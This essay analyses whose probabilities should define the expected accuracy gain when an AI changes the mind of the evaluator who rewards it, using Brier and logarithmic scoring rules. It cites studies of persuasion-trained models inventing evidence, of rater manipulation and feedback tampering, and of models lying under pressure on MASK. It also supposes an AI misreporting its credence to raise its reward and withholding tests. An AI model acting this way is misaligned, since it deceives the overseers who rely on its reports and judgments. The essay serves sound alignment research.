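# Whose probabilities define the expected accuracy gain from an AI's influence on an evaluator

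## What does it mean for an AI to make an evaluator more accurate?

An evaluator is a person or model whose judgment of an AI's work serves as feedback or reward for that AI. Many language models are trained partly on such judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to the ratings, then trains the model to produce outputs that score well on that function. Outside training, a programmer who reviews an AI's code before merging it into a product does much the same job.

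An AI can earn a better rating by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator thinks of the work. Changing the evaluator's view is often welcome. If the AI explains why an odd-looking piece of code is safe, the rating rises because the evaluator understands the code better. But the AI can also raise the rating by citing a test it never ran. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF without further constraints probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means, and suggests that the authoritative tone of many chatbots may already be an example.

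*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, and "feedback tampering" for the case where the agent influences how people train or update the reward function. In this account, the user assumes that certain conditions hold, under which the reward function will come to match what the user wants, and the agent tampers if it makes any of those conditions fail. When the reward function is a computer program, the conditions are fairly easy to list (for instance, the agent leaves the source code alone). They are much harder to list when the reward comes from a person's judgment, because nobody wants to forbid the AI from having any effect on that judgment. We therefore need a test that distinguishes explaining from tampering.

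The size of the change in an evaluator's belief is a bad test of whether an AI has made the evaluator more accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, with a second language model as the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds of argument. For the smaller of the two main models, facing a juror who started at 0.10, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented evidence increased from about one claim per game to more than six. Misrepresentation, coercive language and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with large shifts in the juror's belief. Logical argument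 was also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish between these strategies.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of AI persuasion generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after they see AI-generated material. In one study, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and by 9 after a conversation with another person. These figures alone don't show whether people ended up closer to the right answers. Carroll and colleagues note that many changes in belief are good for people, as when a news service keeps its readers informed, so it would also be a mistake to treat every shift as harmful.

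Another approach is to judge the method of persuasion. Wei and colleagues sort persuasion into 42 strategies and count 11 of them as misaligned, including false information and threats. A list like this covers the invented test result, but it is harder to apply to an example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. The crashes all happened, but hearing about them makes your estimate of the danger less accurate.

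The accuracy test is instead about the result, namely whether the influence left the evaluator with more accurate beliefs than before. The truth is usually still unknown when one has to decide, so the test has to use expected accuracy. Philosophers use a closely related idea in their work on when to defer to experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) formulates a principle on which deferring to an expert involves expecting the expert's opinions to be more accurate than your own. But an expectation is an average over the ways the world might be, so it has to be weighted by somebody's probabilities.

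### Measuring accuracy

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. An evaluator who thinks a claim is 60 percent likely to be true has a credence of 0.60 in it. A scoring rule gives each credence a score once the truth is known. Here the score is a penalty, so lower is better.

The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.60 therefore gets a penalty of 0.4² = 0.16 if the claim is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to the actual outcome. For a credence of 0.60, it is 0.51 if the claim is true and 0.92 if it is false. The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for a credence of 0.99 in a false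 claim and infinite for full certainty in one.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that every credence expects itself to score better than any other fixed credence. For the Brier rule this takes one line of algebra. Suppose you think the claim has probability p, and you ask how well some credence q will do. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (q − p)² depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p. So if your probability is 0.60, you expect 0.60 to do better than any other number.

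Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property, such as the plain distance between credence and truth, without the square. Someone who believes 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.48 from a credence of 0.60, but only 0.40 from a credence of 1. By this measure, the person would do better to become certain without having learned anything. An accuracy test with such a penalty would be useless for telling explanation from tampering, since it would count overconfidence as an improvement. Economists usually value strict propriety because people paid by such a rule do best to report what they really believe. It matters here because it ensures that no fixed change to your credence counts as an expected gain by your current probabilities.

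### A worked example

Suppose an AI submits a change to a program, and the claim is "this code change has no serious flaw". The evaluator reads the change and gives the claim a credence of 0.60. The AI then explains its work, and the evaluator's credence rises to 0.90.

The accuracy gain is the evaluator's penalty before the AI's influence minus the penalty after it. On the Brier rule, if the change has no serious flaw, the penalty falls from 0.16 to 0.01, a gain of +0.15. If the change does have a serious flaw, the penalty rises from 0.36 to 0.81, a gain of −0.45. The loss is three times the size of the gain because the evaluator has ended up confident, and the Brier rule heavily penalizes confidence in a falsehood.

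Now let p be the probability that the change has no serious flaw. The expected gain is

0.15p − 0.45(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.45.

The evaluator's two credences fix everything in this formula except p. The value of p depends on the judging distribution, meaning whose probabilities one uses to average the gain over the ways the world might be. One could use the AI's own credence, on the ground that the AI knows the code best, but an AI that believes its own claim will then tend to approve of its own persuasion. One could instead use the evaluator's credence from before or after the explanation, or that of a reference forecaster, a third party whose credences stand in for the unknown truth. Or one could wait until someone finds out whether the code had a flaw, at which point p is 1 or 0. The table gives the expected gain for each option, using plausible values of p for the AI (0.95) and the forecaster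 (0.70).

| Judging distribution | p | Expected Brier gain | Expected logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.95 | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| The evaluator after the explanation | 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| The reference forecaster | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| The evaluator before the explanation | 0.60 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| The truth, if there is no serious flaw | 1 | +0.15 | +0.41 |
| The truth, if there is a serious flaw | 0 | −0.45 | −1.39 |

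So the same explanation, with the same effect on the same evaluator, passes the test if we use the AI's probabilities and fails it if we use the forecaster's or the evaluator's initial ones. The three disagree about the influence because they disagree about the code, not because any of them made an arithmetic mistake.

The negative figure for the evaluator's old credence is no accident of the numbers. Strict propriety guarantees it for any fixed move away from 0.60. (An evaluator who does not yet know what the AI will show has to average over several possible moves, and that average can come out positive.)

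The calculation takes the evaluator's two credences as given, but in practice someone has to obtain them. A human evaluator can state them, and a developer can try to read them off a language model. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method that does this for a simulated listener, with a few single-word readings at each turn of a conversation. According to the paper, the resulting reward is only as faithful as the listener model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often such claims turn out true. An error in either credence changes the calculated gain. If the evaluator says 0.90 but acts more like someone at 0.80, the formula becomes 0.4p − 0.28, and the gain the forecaster expects changes from −0.03 to exactly zero.

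The expected gain also depends on whether we compare the evaluator's probability after the AI's influence with the one just before it or with the one the evaluator would have reached without it. If the evaluator would have reached 0.80 by reading on without help, the second comparison makes the AI responsible only for the step from 0.80 to 0.90. The expected gain is then 0.2p − 0.17, so the explanation counts as an improvement only if p exceeds 0.85. Experiments on people often include a comparison of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares people who talked with an AI with people who read flip cards instead. On health questions, the AI that had no explicit instruction to manipulate was less likely than the flip cards to strengthen a belief. Carroll and colleagues discuss similar attempts to estimate how people would have changed if left alone, and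 they warn that choosing what counts as "left alone" involves value judgments. The simpler definition, which compares the evaluator's penalty after the influence with the one just before it, avoids that choice but sometimes gives the AI credit or blame for a change that would have happened anyway.

Either way, the test depends only on the evaluator's starting and final credence. If the code is sound, an invented test result that moves the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90 scores the same +0.15 as an honest explanation. Someone who thinks lying is wrong even when it leads people to true beliefs will find this too lenient, and they have a point. In the test's defence, the difference shows up over many cases. Suppose 60 percent of an AI's code changes are sound, and the AI talks the evaluator up from 0.60 to 0.90 whether or not the code is sound. Then the average gain is −0.09 per change. An AI whose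 explanations raise the evaluator's credence mostly when the code is sound will do better.

### The general formula and the threshold

The example has a general form. Write q₀ for the evaluator's old credence and q₁ for the new one. For any strictly proper rule, define the divergence from p to q as the extra penalty that someone with credence p expects from using q in place of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The expected gain is then

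divergence from p to q₀, minus divergence from p to q₁.

The proof compares the expected penalties of q₀ and q₁ under p. Each equals the expected penalty of p itself plus the divergence from p to that distribution, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the difference between the two divergences. If p represents your beliefs, you therefore expect an influence to improve the evaluator's accuracy exactly when it brings the evaluator's beliefs closer to yours.

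For the Brier rule the divergence is the squared distance (q − p)², as the algebra above showed. The AI at 0.95 is 0.35 away from the old credence and 0.05 away from the new one, so the gain is 0.1225 − 0.0025 = 0.12. The forecaster at 0.70 is 0.10 away from the old credence and 0.20 away from the new one, which gives 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. For the logarithmic rule the divergence is the quantity that information theorists call relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

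p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Although the forecaster calculates a negative expected gain, the forecaster agrees with the AI that the evaluator should move up, because 0.70 is above 0.60, and objects only to how far the evaluator moved. By the forecaster's probability, an explanation that left the evaluator at 0.70 would have had the highest possible expected gain, +0.01, and one that left the evaluator anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80 would still have been an improvement.

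Although each Brier divergence is a quadratic function of p, their difference is a straight line, because the p² terms cancel. For the Brier rule it works out as

expected gain = (q₁ − q₀)(2p − q₀ − q₁).

The expected gain is linear in p under every other scoring rule too, because it equals p times the gain if the claim is true plus (1 − p) times the gain if it is false. Strict propriety makes the expected gain negative at p = q₀ and positive at p = q₁, so it crosses zero exactly once, at a threshold between the two credences. If the influence is upward, everyone whose credence is above the threshold expects it to help, and everyone below expects it to do harm. If the influence is downward, the sides swap. Under the Brier rule, the threshold is the midpoint between the old and new credences. In the code example the midpoint is 0.75, and the AI and the forecaster are on opposite sides of it.

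The slope of the line measures how much the expected accuracy gain depends on the choice of judging distribution. Under the Brier rule, the slope is twice the size of the move, so the choice matters more when an influence moves the evaluator further. For a move of 0.30, the slope is 0.6. The AI and the original evaluator differ by 0.35 in their probabilities about the code, so they differ by 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 about the value of the explanation. If the explanation had moved the evaluator only from 0.60 to 0.65, the same disagreement about the code would have produced a difference of 0.035.

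By contrast, the influences in the Old Bailey experiment were very large. A juror who starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.86 ends at 0.96. The Brier threshold for that move is 0.53. The expected accuracy gain is +0.64 for an observer who thinks conviction is 90 percent likely on the real evidence, and −0.40 for one who thinks it is 30 percent likely. The reward that Wei and colleagues used to train their prosecutors was 0.86 in both cases.

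### How much the choice of rule matters

The threshold depends a little on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, moving from 0.60 to 0.90 gains ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.405 if the claim is true and loses ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.386 if it is false. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected gain is 1.792p − 1.386, which is positive when p is above about 0.774.

The corresponding figure for the Brier rule is 0.75. The two rules therefore give opposite verdicts only for someone whose credence lies between 0.75 and 0.774, and nobody in the table has a credence in that range. The logarithmic figures in the table are larger, but the two rules use different units, and the signs agree in every row. In this example, the verdict depends on whether we use the forecaster's probabilities or the AI's, but not on which of the two rules we use.

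The gap between the two thresholds can be much wider than this. If the AI had pushed the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.99, the Brier threshold would be 0.795 and the logarithmic threshold 0.88. As the new credence approaches certainty, the logarithmic threshold approaches 1, because that rule's penalty for being certain of something false is infinite. Anyone worried about an AI talking its evaluators into near-certainty therefore has some reason to prefer the logarithmic rule.

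Other strictly proper rules can disagree more widely. Dorst and colleagues use a representation from the statistician Mark Schervish, in which a strictly proper penalty is a weighted sum over cut-off points. Each cut-off can be read as the credence at which some decision changes. For example, a team might merge a code change into a minor internal tool if its credence in the claim exceeds 0.65, but into a payment system only if it exceeds 0.88. Moving the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90 reverses both decisions, and to the forecaster at 0.70, only the first reversal is right. The expected gain is the sum of (p − t) times the weight at t, over every cut-off t that the move crosses, and the approval threshold is the weighted average of those cut-offs. The Brier rule weights all cut-offs equally, so its threshold is the midpoint, 0.75. The logarithmic rule puts more weight near 0 and 1, which raises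 the threshold to 0.774.

The choice of weights can therefore put the threshold anywhere strictly between 0.60 and 0.90. Under a rule with most of its weight near 0.62, the forecaster would approve. Under every strictly proper rule, the AI, at 0.95, approves and the original evaluator objects. For people with probabilities in between, whether they approve depends partly on which mistakes they think matter.

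Some philosophers have argued that the Brier rule is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues lean towards allowing many measures, partly because expecting someone to do better on the Brier rule is a weak condition for deference. They construct a case in which a person expects an expert to do better than themselves on the Brier rule for every claim under discussion, yet would not raise their own credence in a particular claim to match the expert's high credence. On their view, real deference requires an expected improvement on every reasonable measure. An accuracy test could likewise require a positive expected gain under all strictly proper rules. In the code example, that would raise the threshold for approval from 0.75 to 0.90, so that only someone at least as confident as the persuaded evaluator could be sure to approve. That seems too strict for everyday explanations.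 The Brier rule is easier to calculate with, and for moves of ordinary size it rarely gives a different result from the logarithmic rule.

### Market scoring rules

The accuracy gain already has a use outside AI, as a way to pay traders in prediction markets. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, under which the market always displays a current probability that anyone may replace. When the truth comes out, each trader receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced, which is exactly the accuracy gain of the change. Under the quadratic rule as written in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007), with stakes of one dollar, a trader who moves the price on our code change from 0.60 to 0.90 collects 15 cents if the code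 is sound and pays 45 cents if it isn't. Because traders can lose money, Hanson has them deposit enough to cover their worst case.

A trader's expected profit, calculated from their own credence, is positive whenever that credence differs from the displayed price, and it is largest when they enter exactly what they believe. A trader who believed 0.95 would expect 12 cents from moving the price to 0.90 and 12.25 cents from moving it to 0.95.

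If one trader moves the price from 0.60 to 0.75 and another moves it from 0.75 to 0.90, their payments sum to what a single trader would have got for the whole move. Similarly, when an AI explains itself in many small steps, the total accuracy gain on a fixed claim depends only on the evaluator's first and last credence, so moving that credence up, down and up again adds nothing to the total.

Rewards for movement can lack this property. In Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a human will come to think about a question, and a second model is rewarded for showing the human something that moves their opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The predictions are meant to settle at what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger relates the idea to Katja Grace's earlier proposal to pay a liar whenever the liar's information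 changes your mind. Paul Christiano gave up on that scheme because a liar who plans ahead would break the information into tiny pieces to collect more money. Hubinger proposes to avoid this problem by training the second model to optimize only the reward for its current step. The reward still depends on how far the human's opinion moves, whether or not it moves toward the truth, and Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a false answer if false arguments convince people better than true ones. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the market idea to groups of language models, which trade on propositions until the price settles at a probability that reflects their collective belief.

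Hanson's design assumes that people can verify the variables afterwards with little controversy, which evaluators of AI work often can't assume. Given that assumption, whoever runs the market never needs a judging distribution, because traders form expectations with their own probabilities, at their own risk, and are paid according to the verified values. A serious flaw in a code change may surface after a year, or never, so a training process that rewards the AI today has no verified outcome to use. If it rewards the expected gain instead, it has to take p from someone. With p from the AI, the explanation in our example earns a reward of +0.12, even if the code contains a flaw that will later make the realised gain −0.45.

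## What happens if the AI's own beliefs are used?

If a developer calculates the expected accuracy gain with the AI's own credence, a, the gain under the Brier rule is (a − q₀)² − (a − q₁)². The AI can't change q₀, the evaluator's starting credence, so the expected gain is largest when its influence moves q₁, the evaluator's credence afterward, to a. The evaluator then believes exactly what the AI believes, whatever that is. The same holds for every other strictly proper rule.

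The truth about the code appears nowhere in this calculation. Say the AI has a credence of 0.95 that its code change has no serious flaw, and it talks the evaluator up from 0.60 to 0.95. The expected gain is 0.1225. If the change does have a serious flaw, the evaluator's penalty has in fact risen from 0.36 to 0.9025. Now take another AI that has spotted the flaw, has a credence of 0.05 that the change is sound, and talks the evaluator down to 0.05. It expects a gain of 0.3025. Each AI has achieved the best result available by its own probabilities, and the two numbers don't reveal which AI is right. (If the evaluator had started at 0.40 instead, the two gains would have been the other way round.)

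The procedure is therefore circular. Whether the explanation improved the evaluator's accuracy depends on whether the code is sound, and the developer is relying on the AI that wrote the explanation to judge that. If the AI is wrong about the code, its estimate of the accuracy gained by persuading people that the code is sound will be wrong in the same direction.

The circularity is worst when the AI and the evaluator disagree strongly, which is also when a check would be most useful. If the AI brings the evaluator all the way to its own view, the expected gain is (a − q₀)², which grows with the initial disagreement. For an AI at 0.99 and an evaluator at 0.10, the expected gain is 0.79. A disagreement this large might mean that the AI knows something important or that it has made a serious mistake, but the formula gives the same expected gain in both cases.

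### Error, distortion and misreporting

The AI's probabilities can mislead the developer in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

One possibility is that the AI makes an honest error. For example, it reads the code carefully, overlooks a bug, and reports the confidence it really has, so a lie detector would find nothing wrong.

Training can also distort what the AI believes. If raters prefer code that comes with confident assurances, training on their ratings might teach the model to give assurances, but it might also make the model more confident in its work than the evidence warrants. Its reports would then match beliefs that are biased towards approval. This bias is worse than occasional honest error because the mistakes don't cancel out over many cases. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.95 that each of its code changes is sound, but only 70 percent are, and it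 raises the evaluator's credence from 0.60 to 0.90 every time. The expected accuracy gain calculated from the AI's credence is +0.12 per change, but the actual average is −0.03.

Finally, the AI may misreport its beliefs. Suppose its credence is 0.70 when it moves the evaluator from 0.60 to 0.90. The calculated gain is −0.03 if it reports 0.70 and +0.15 if it reports 1. For any upward move, the calculated gain increases linearly with the reported credence, so an AI whose reward depends on this number does best to report 1. The AI would then be setting its own reward. Hanson's market scoring rules avoid this problem because they pay traders according to what turned out to be true.

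Even if the AI has no such incentive, asking for its credence may not work, because its answer can depend on what someone seems to want to hear. In an experiment described in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive. When the prompt pressed them towards a false answer, their accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on average. They gave in to the pressure in 19.4 percent of trials, and changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 6.1 percent. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, recognized 73 percent of the deceptive statements at baseline and 55 percent when pressed towards a false answer. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' beliefs changed or only their answers. But if the evaluator's opinion is visible in the prompt, the AI's stated credence may partly reflect that opinion.

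Whether an AI's beliefs are accurate is a separate question from what it wants. An AI that fully shares the evaluator's goals can still be wrong about the code, and better goals would not correct that mistake. Another AI can be right about the code and want it merged regardless, because its reward depends on the number of merges. Better information would only help this second AI mislead people. If the developer can read both AIs' credences accurately, a test that uses those credences catches the second AI but passes the first.

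### Honest evidence

If the AI couldn't argue and could influence the evaluator only through honest evidence, such as by running a test of the code and showing the result, whatever it is, the evaluator would be protected from invented results. But this wouldn't make the AI's expectations any more neutral.

*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves a general result about two people who start with different beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. Each person expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to their own current belief, and expects more informative evidence to bring it closer still.

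Suppose the AI's credence is 0.9 and the evaluator's is 0.5. They agree that the test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the code is sound. A pass would raise the evaluator to 0.8, and a fail would lower the evaluator to 0.2. The AI thinks a pass has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. So the AI expects the evaluator's credence to end, on average, at

0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

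The evaluator, who thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, expects their credence after the test to average 0.5, the same as before it. This is an instance of the martingale property, which means that the average of your possible future credences, weighted by your current probabilities, equals your current credence. The evaluator also expects the AI's credence to fall, on average, from 0.9 to about 0.83. The table shows the same calculation for tests of different accuracy.

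| Accuracy of the test | Evaluator's average credence afterwards, by the AI's probabilities | AI's average credence afterwards, by the evaluator's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 65% | 0.536 | 0.886 |
| 80% | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| 90% | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| 95% | 0.824 | 0.658 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.500 |

Both sides expect to agree more after the test, and each expects the other to change its beliefs more. Kartik and colleagues show that, in general, both parties expect better evidence to shrink their disagreement further if disagreement is the difference between their average beliefs.

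Their theorem holds only under certain conditions. One test counts as more informative than another only if adding noise to the stronger test's results could produce the weaker test's results. When the unknown quantity can take many values, the two starting beliefs and the test results must also satisfy ordering requirements, which roughly ensure that a higher result always points to a higher value. Any starting beliefs and any test satisfy those requirements when a claim is simply true or false, but the two parties must still agree on how reliable the test is.

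The figure of 0.644 depends on the AI's opinion of the code. The evaluator's credence after the test will average 0.68 if the code is sound and 0.32 if it is flawed. The AI weights these averages by 0.9 and 0.1 because that is how likely it thinks each case is. So when an AI predicts that the evidence will move the evaluator toward its view, it is repeating what it already thinks about the code, and it would make the same prediction just as sincerely if it were mistaken.

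The test itself still helps the evaluator. If the evaluator starts at 0.5, an 80 percent accurate test lowers its Brier penalty by 0.09 on average, whether the code is sound or flawed. The AI's errors cause harm when it uses its own expectations to choose which evidence to produce and show.

### Do people expect this too?

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested the theorem's predictions on about 600 people in the United States, recruited online in 2024. The statements in the experiment concerned facts people naturally disagree about, such as whether rhino horn is made of keratin. In the main treatment, 202 participants first gave their own credence in a statement. They then saw the credence that a group of earlier participants had all reported for it, and whether the signals that group went on to receive were 65 or 90 percent accurate. They did not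 see the signals. They predicted the group's average credence after the signals, and could earn a bonus for a correct prediction.

When the participant and the group started within 5 percentage points of each other, participants predicted almost no average change, which is close to what Bayes' rule requires. The predicted change was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the 65 percent signals and about 5 points for the 90 percent signals. When the two started further apart, participants expected the evidence to bring the group towards their own view. They predicted that the gap would shrink by 12 points with the weaker signals and 17 points with the stronger ones.

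So people expect evidence to prove them right, but they pay surprisingly little attention to how good the evidence is. The AI in the table with a belief of 0.9 should expect the gap to narrow by about 4 points with a test that is right 65 percent of the time, and by about 26 points with one that is right 90 percent of the time. Agranov and Detkova found that the stronger signals made a clear difference only when the two sides had started far apart, and made essentially none for the three politically charged statements.

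Their main explanation is that participants expected other people's final credences to depend only weakly on the quality of the evidence. People's real final credences were bunched towards 50 percent, and participants predicted even more bunching. Where Bayes' rule put two final credences 10 percentage points apart, the real ones differed by about 6 points on average and the predicted ones by about 4. People in the experiment gave a signal a little under half the weight that Bayes' rule gives it. If the evaluator at 0.5 responds to an 80 percent accurate test in the same way, a pass raises them only to about 0.65, and the AI should expect them to end at 0.57 on average, where the Bayesian calculation gives 0.644. An AI that assumes its evaluators are perfect Bayesians will therefore overestimate the effect of its evidence, in addition to any mistake it makes about the code.

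### Why an honest AI might hold evidence back

An AI that judges influence by its own probabilities can also have a reason to withhold genuine evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) analysed a model in which this happens even though the adviser and the decision maker want the same thing. The decision maker estimates an unknown number, and both want the squared error to be as small as possible. They disagree only in their prior opinion of what the number is likely to be. The adviser can make an effort to find evidence and may then show it or keep quiet, but cannot fake it. Squared error is the same kind of measure as the Brier penalty, so the adviser is in effect trying to maximize the decision maker's accuracy, as judged by the adviser's own probabilities.

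Suppose the decision maker's initial estimate is 0 and the adviser's is 1, each gives the evidence and their initial estimate equal weight, and the decision maker infers nothing from silence. If the evidence points to −1, the adviser's estimate becomes 0, and showing the evidence would move the decision maker from 0 to −0.5, so the adviser hides it. If the evidence points to −3, the adviser's estimate becomes −1, and showing the evidence would move the decision maker to −1.5, which is closer to −1 than 0 is, so the adviser shows it. The adviser hides mildly unwelcome evidence, between −2 and 0, but shows evidence that is more strongly unwelcome.

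A sensible decision maker would expect this and become suspicious of silence. In Che and Kartik's equilibrium, the decision maker reacts to silence by moving away from the adviser's opinion, but the adviser still withholds some evidence whenever the two would disagree after seeing it.

Disagreement also has an advantage in this model. An adviser who thinks the decision maker is wrong expects evidence to change the decision maker's mind, so the adviser works harder to find it. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser's effort matters, a decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely. If effort is fixed, the like-minded adviser is best. For the same reason, an AI that disagrees with its evaluator might look harder for relevant tests, but the evaluator should be less willing to assume that the AI has reported all of them.

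The problem also arises for a plain true-or-false claim, and before anyone knows the result of the test. Suppose the evaluator already has a credence of 0.95 that the code is sound, and the AI can run an 80 percent accurate test. A pass would raise the evaluator to 0.987, and a fail would lower the evaluator to 0.826. If the code is sound, the small benefit of a pass does not make up for the occasional harm of a misleading fail, and the evaluator's Brier penalty rises by 0.0037 on average. If the code is flawed, the penalty falls by 0.1617 on average. For an AI whose credence is p, the expected gain from running and reporting the test is

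0.1617 − 0.1654p,

which is negative when p is above about 0.978. An AI that is 99 percent sure therefore expects an honest, relevant and fairly reliable test to make the evaluator less accurate. If it follows its own probabilities, it won't run the test. (Hiding a result that one already knows to be misleading raises different questions.) The evaluator, at 0.95, expects the same test to improve their accuracy by about 0.005.

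Withholding the test spares the evaluator a very small loss if the AI is right, but forgoes an expected improvement about 44 times as large if the AI is wrong. The AI accepts this risk because it thinks it is very unlikely to be wrong, yet the test was one of the few things that could have shown that it was.

This result depends on the scoring rule and on how confident the evaluator already is. With an 80 percent accurate test, the Brier rule can give an AI that is sure of the claim a reason to withhold the test only if the evaluator's credence is above about 0.71. The logarithmic rule never gives it such a reason. If the claim is true, the expected logarithmic gain from a test equals the divergence between the real probabilities of the results and the probabilities the evaluator assigned to them, which is never negative. The same holds if the claim is false. So no AI, however confident,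 expects the test to lower the evaluator's logarithmic accuracy, as long as the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule and everyone agrees how reliable the test is. Switching rules does not remove the basic circularity, however, because an AI making a direct argument still expects the greatest gain from bringing the evaluator to its own credence.

### What the test does catch

Using the AI's beliefs rules out an important kind of influence, leading the evaluator away from what the AI thinks. If the AI's credence that the code is sound is only 0.20 and it talks the evaluator up from 0.60 to 0.90, the expected gain is −0.33. The test also rules out exaggeration. If an AI with a credence of 0.70 talks the evaluator up from 0.60 to 0.90, it overshoots its own credence by so much that it expects the evaluator to be less accurate than before. All this assumes that the developer can find out the AI's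 real credence.

Using the AI's own beliefs makes the test a kind of honesty standard, and several related standards give different results. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, so a sincere belief does not excuse a falsehood. It treats a falsehood as negligent if the system could feasibly have known better. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a lie must differ from what the speaker believes and be made with the intention that the listener accept it.

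The table applies each standard to an AI that sets out to convince an evaluator that its code is sound.

| Case | Expected gain by the AI's probabilities | Is it a lie? | Is it deception? | Is it truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI believes the code is sound, and is wrong | Positive | No | No | No, and negligent if the AI could have known better |
| The AI believes the code is flawed, and is right | Negative | Yes | Yes | No |
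| The AI believes the code is flawed, and is wrong | Negative | Yes | No, since the evaluator ends up with a true belief about the code | Yes |
| The AI rightly believes the code is sound, and invents a test result to prove it | Positive | Yes, about the test | Yes, about the test | No, about the test |

The invented test result passes because the calculation covers only the claim about the code. If the calculation also covered the claim "this test was run", the influence would fail. But someone has to decide which claims to include, and an AI that wants to mislead has an incentive to do so about a claim nobody thought to list.

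### Honesty and accuracy in language models

Detecting when an AI leads people away from its own beliefs requires a way to find out what it believes. MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, attempts this for language models. It contains 1,500 examples, each built around a factual statement, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with related questions added for yes-or-no facts to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model then identifies which version of the fact each answer supports. MASK counts an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer, and a neutral answer as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

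Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. The rank correlation with training compute across 27 models was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Despite the negative correlation, the researchers wrote in a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark* that they were confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it gets worse.

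These models are now old, and newer ones can do much better. The highest honesty scores on the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, are about 96 percent. But the score counts every response that isn't a lie, including evasive answers and cases where the model had no stable belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old pattern of high accuracy and lower honesty, while two were highly accurate and much more honest than the trend predicted. That preview gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about particular models, but together with the leaderboard it suggests that developers can train for honesty separately from accuracy.

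*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives more direct evidence for this. Its method roughly halved how often two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, contradicted their own elicited beliefs on held-out MASK examples. One variant produced very low lie rates on QwQ because the model often failed to answer the question it was asked. It never finished its reasoning in 32 percent of cases under pressure, and about 10 percent of its replies answered a question it had made up.

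A developer has more reason to trust an AI's own credences as models become more knowledgeable, but a more knowledgeable model will not necessarily report its credences honestly. MASK is limited as a way to measure them because it records which version of a fact the model accepts, whereas the accuracy test requires a probability. It also treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its real belief, so a model that misreports its beliefs consistently, in neutral settings as well as under pressure, would score as honest.

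### The case for the AI's beliefs

Still, a serious argument for using the AI's probabilities is that the AI may know the most. It wrote the code, may have run hundreds of tests, and can hold more of the program in view than a person with twenty minutes for the review. If the evaluator starts at 0.60 only because they haven't had time to look, a rule that relies on that probability alone would block explanations that help them.

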